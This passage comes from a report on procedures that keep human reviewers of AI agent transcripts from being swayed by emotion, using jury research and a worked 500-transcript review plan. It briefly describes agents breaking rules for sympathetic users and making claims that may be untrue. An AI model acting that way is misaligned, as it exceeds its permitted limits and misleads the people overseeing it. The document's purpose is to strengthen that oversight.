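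### Comparing cases side by side

A reviewer who sees only one transcript may have little to judge it against except their own reaction. If they see the widow's transcript next to one in which the agent broke the same rule for a rude landlord facing the same loss, they have to explain any difference between the two scores.

What the reviewer compares matters a lot, however. Arena's voters see two answers side by side and still tend to favour enthusiastic ones, perhaps because the comparison makes the difference in tone more obvious. The Rokia experiments are only weak evidence that comparison helps, since adding statistics to her story made students give less but didn't necessarily improve their judgment.

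It is probably safer to compare each transcript with a few reference cases whose scores the team has already agreed. The supplier might use one breach that scored 2 and another that scored 4, both described in plain language, because a horrifying reference case could make an ordinary breach look trivial. This method is a reasonable inference from how people compare things, but it hasn't been tested as a remedy for emotion.

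### Independent verdicts and discussion

Reviewers should finish reading and decide on their own before they talk to each other. Otherwise, one person's pity or anger can become everyone's starting point. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises an experiment that let some mock jurors talk after hearing one side's evidence but before hearing the other's. These juries later gave more weight to the evidence they heard after talking, perhaps because they felt they had already dealt with the earlier evidence. The experiment tested discussion in general, not emotion.

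Independent verdicts can reveal disagreement, but they can't cancel the effect of a feeling that all the reviewers share. In the audit, reviewers passed faulty items 60% of the time in emotional versions and 44% in neutral ones. If three reviewers vote independently, the chance that a majority passes an item is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's pass rate. That chance is 65% for the emotional versions and 41% for the neutral ones, so voting widens the gap from 16 points to 24.

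Voting is more useful for faults that most reviewers catch. If one reviewer misses 26% of faults in emotional versions and 10% in neutral ones, a majority vote of three such reviewers misses about 17% and 3%. The team misses fewer faults in both versions, but the gap between versions only falls from 16 to about 14 percentage points. If emotion shifts all the reviewers' severity scores by the same amount, averaging the scores doesn't change that shift.

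Discussion can strengthen a bias. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*, showed 631 mock jurors, mostly adults from jury rolls, publicity that either gave incriminating facts about a defendant or was likely to arouse negative emotions. Instructions did not reduce the influence of either kind of publicity, and deliberation increased it.

Sklansky, on the other hand, concludes that instructions to disregard evidence work better when jurors deliberate. Both findings could be right. Deliberation can help when one member remembers the rule and corrects the others, but members who start with the same reaction may only find more reasons for it. A release committee should therefore collect written verdicts before members discuss the case, and ask anyone who changes theirs to name the fact that persuaded them.

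### Delay

Waiting before making a decision can reduce some kinds of bias. Kramer and colleagues found that a delay of several days between pretrial publicity and the trial removed the bias from incriminating facts, but not the bias from emotional publicity. According to The Jury Expert (2014), a 1986 study found no benefit from waiting a week, although research on delay is limited.

If facts fade faster than feelings, a reviewer who reads the widow's transcript on Monday and scores it on Friday may remember their pity better than the missing approval. Oschatz and Marker also found that the influence of stories can last for months. A team that uses a delay should have reviewers reread the log before they decide.

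A short break may be more useful when the mood is left over from another case. Reviewers who have just read something distressing could do unrelated work before the next transcript. The new case didn't cause the mood, so reading it shouldn't bring the mood back. This is plausible, but Kramer's experiment doesn't test it.

### Limiting exposure and rotating reviewers

*The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions* (Bean, 2020) varied how many gruesome photographs people saw during a 27-minute video of a murder trial, when they saw them and for how long. After exclusions, the first experiment had 446 participants and the second had 613. Everyone heard a pathologist describe the victim's wounds.

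| Experiment | Gruesome photographs | Disgust (1 to 5) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 2.76 | 48% |
| First | One, for 30 seconds, first shown in the opening statement | 3.13 | 46% |
| First | One, for 30 seconds, last shown in the closing statement | 3.02 | 52% |
| First | One, for about six minutes | 3.54 | 50% |
| Second | None | 2.70 | 44% |
| Second | One, for about three minutes | 3.22 | 54% |
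| Second | Four, for about three minutes in total | 3.36 | 58% |

In the first experiment, six minutes of exposure caused more disgust than no exposure or brief exposure late in the trial. It also led to longer recommended sentences than no exposure or brief early exposure, but it didn't affect verdicts. Timing made no clear difference. In the second experiment, the four photographs reliably increased guilty verdicts compared with none. One photograph didn't, but the difference between one and four wasn't reliable either.

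The strongest case is therefore for limiting how long reviewers look at a picture. A reviewer who leaves a photograph open while filling in the form may become more disgusted without learning anything new. They could write down what it shows and close it. The case for showing fewer pictures is weaker, and an extra picture may contain evidence the others lack. The experiments also don't show that shortening a distressing transcript would have the same effect as limiting viewing time, and the part left out might clear the agent.

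Rotating reviewers between topics limits their exposure over weeks instead of minutes. Reviewers who change topics before they get used to a particular harm may not start to score it too low. But staff who work with distressing material have described reacting most strongly to new kinds, so rotation might replace scores that are too low with scores that are too high. The team also loses some expertise. Relief from distressing work is a better reason to rotate people than the repetition effect that Pillai and colleagues measured, which is too small to justify much disruption by itself.

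If a team does rotate its reviewers, it should move only half of those on a topic at a time. Each topic then has both experienced and new reviewers, and a growing gap between their scores would be a reason to investigate.

### A procedure for 500 transcripts

In this example, the electricity supplier has ten reviewers and two weeks to review 500 transcripts. A coordinator who gives no verdicts prepares the queue. In the list below, "tested on emotion" means an experiment varied emotional material and tried a similar measure, even if the measure didn't clearly work. "Tested on something close" means the experiment used a different measure or source of bias. "Untested" means the step rests on reasoning rather than either kind of experiment.

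1. The coordinator removes the models' names, prepares a plain list of facts with line numbers for each transcript, and adds 50 test transcripts. The order is random, so that one reviewer doesn't get a long run of distressing cases. *Tested on something close:* black-and-white photographs.

2. The reviewer sees a short instruction that explains which reactions don't count and why. *Tested on emotion:* an early instruction lowered convictions, but didn't clearly remove an effect of the photographs.

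3. Using the list of facts, the reviewer first checks whether the agent's claims are true, then records whether it broke the rule and how much harm the breach could have caused. Each answer cites a line. *Tested on something close:* belief in repeated headlines, and early leanings in a mock trial.

4. The reviewer compares the breach with the two reference cases and records a severity score. *Untested.*

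5. The reviewer states the rule that would give every similar case the same score, or marks the guidelines as unclear. *Tested on something close:* judges who read about a class action.

6. The reviewer opens the original whenever the supplier's rule for altered material requires it. If that applies to 90 transcripts, the coordinator draws the random sample of 60 from the other 410. The reviewer records any change of verdict and the line that caused it, and doesn't keep upsetting material open longer than necessary. *Tested on emotion:* longer exposure to a photograph increased disgust and recommended sentences, but not guilty verdicts.

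7. A second reviewer judges about 100 of the transcripts without seeing the first verdict. These include every case with a severity of 4 or 5, every case where the first reviewer found the guidelines unclear or changed a verdict without citing a relevant line, and 25 others picked at random. The second reviewer also starts from the list of facts. *Tested on something close:* jurors who talked before they had heard all the evidence.

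8. If the two verdicts differ, the reviewers discuss the case, and either may change their verdict by citing the log. If they still disagree, a third person reads both sets of reasons and the relevant lines, then decides. The team keeps all the original verdicts. *Untested:* ordinary discussion strengthened emotional bias in the publicity experiment, and nobody there had to cite evidence for a change of mind.

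9. Every few months, half of the reviewers on each distressing topic move to another. *Untested.*

At ten minutes each, the 500 first reviews, 50 test items and 100 second reviews would take about 108 hours, or 11 hours per reviewer. The 25 random second reviews are worth the time because the others mostly depend on the first reviewer noticing a problem. Without the random ones, a case where the first reviewer confidently excused an emotionally moving agent would not get a second review.

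To find out whether the procedure works, the supplier can use the matched versions from its audit. It should choose five of the ten reviewers at random to start first, because people who have learned the new steps may keep following them even on the old form. The team then compares the emotional shift in the two groups. Four pass rates now have some uncertainty, so the number of verdicts needed for each is roughly:

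7.85 × [sum of p(1 − p) for the four pass rates] / (old shift − new shift)²

If the old shift is 16 points and the new procedure removes it, the team needs about 300 verdicts for each pass rate, or 1,200 in all. At 50 test verdicts every two weeks, that would take almost a year. If the procedure only halves the shift, the team needs about 4,800 verdicts in all, so it would probably have to hold dedicated test sessions.

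The team also has to check the neutral versions. If reviewers with the new form also become stricter on these, the form has changed their general standard, as the additions in Sandberg's experiments may have done. Analysing faulty and sound items separately, as in the audit, would show whether the change is an improvement.

A successful test of the whole procedure wouldn't show which steps mattered. Sandberg and colleagues randomized each addition separately, so that chance decided who received it, and the same design could help here. The supplier could add the reference cases to a random half of its test forms and, in a separate random draw, add the question about a general rule to half of all the forms. Every verdict would then count towards both comparisons, and the supplier could drop a step that took time without reducing the shift.
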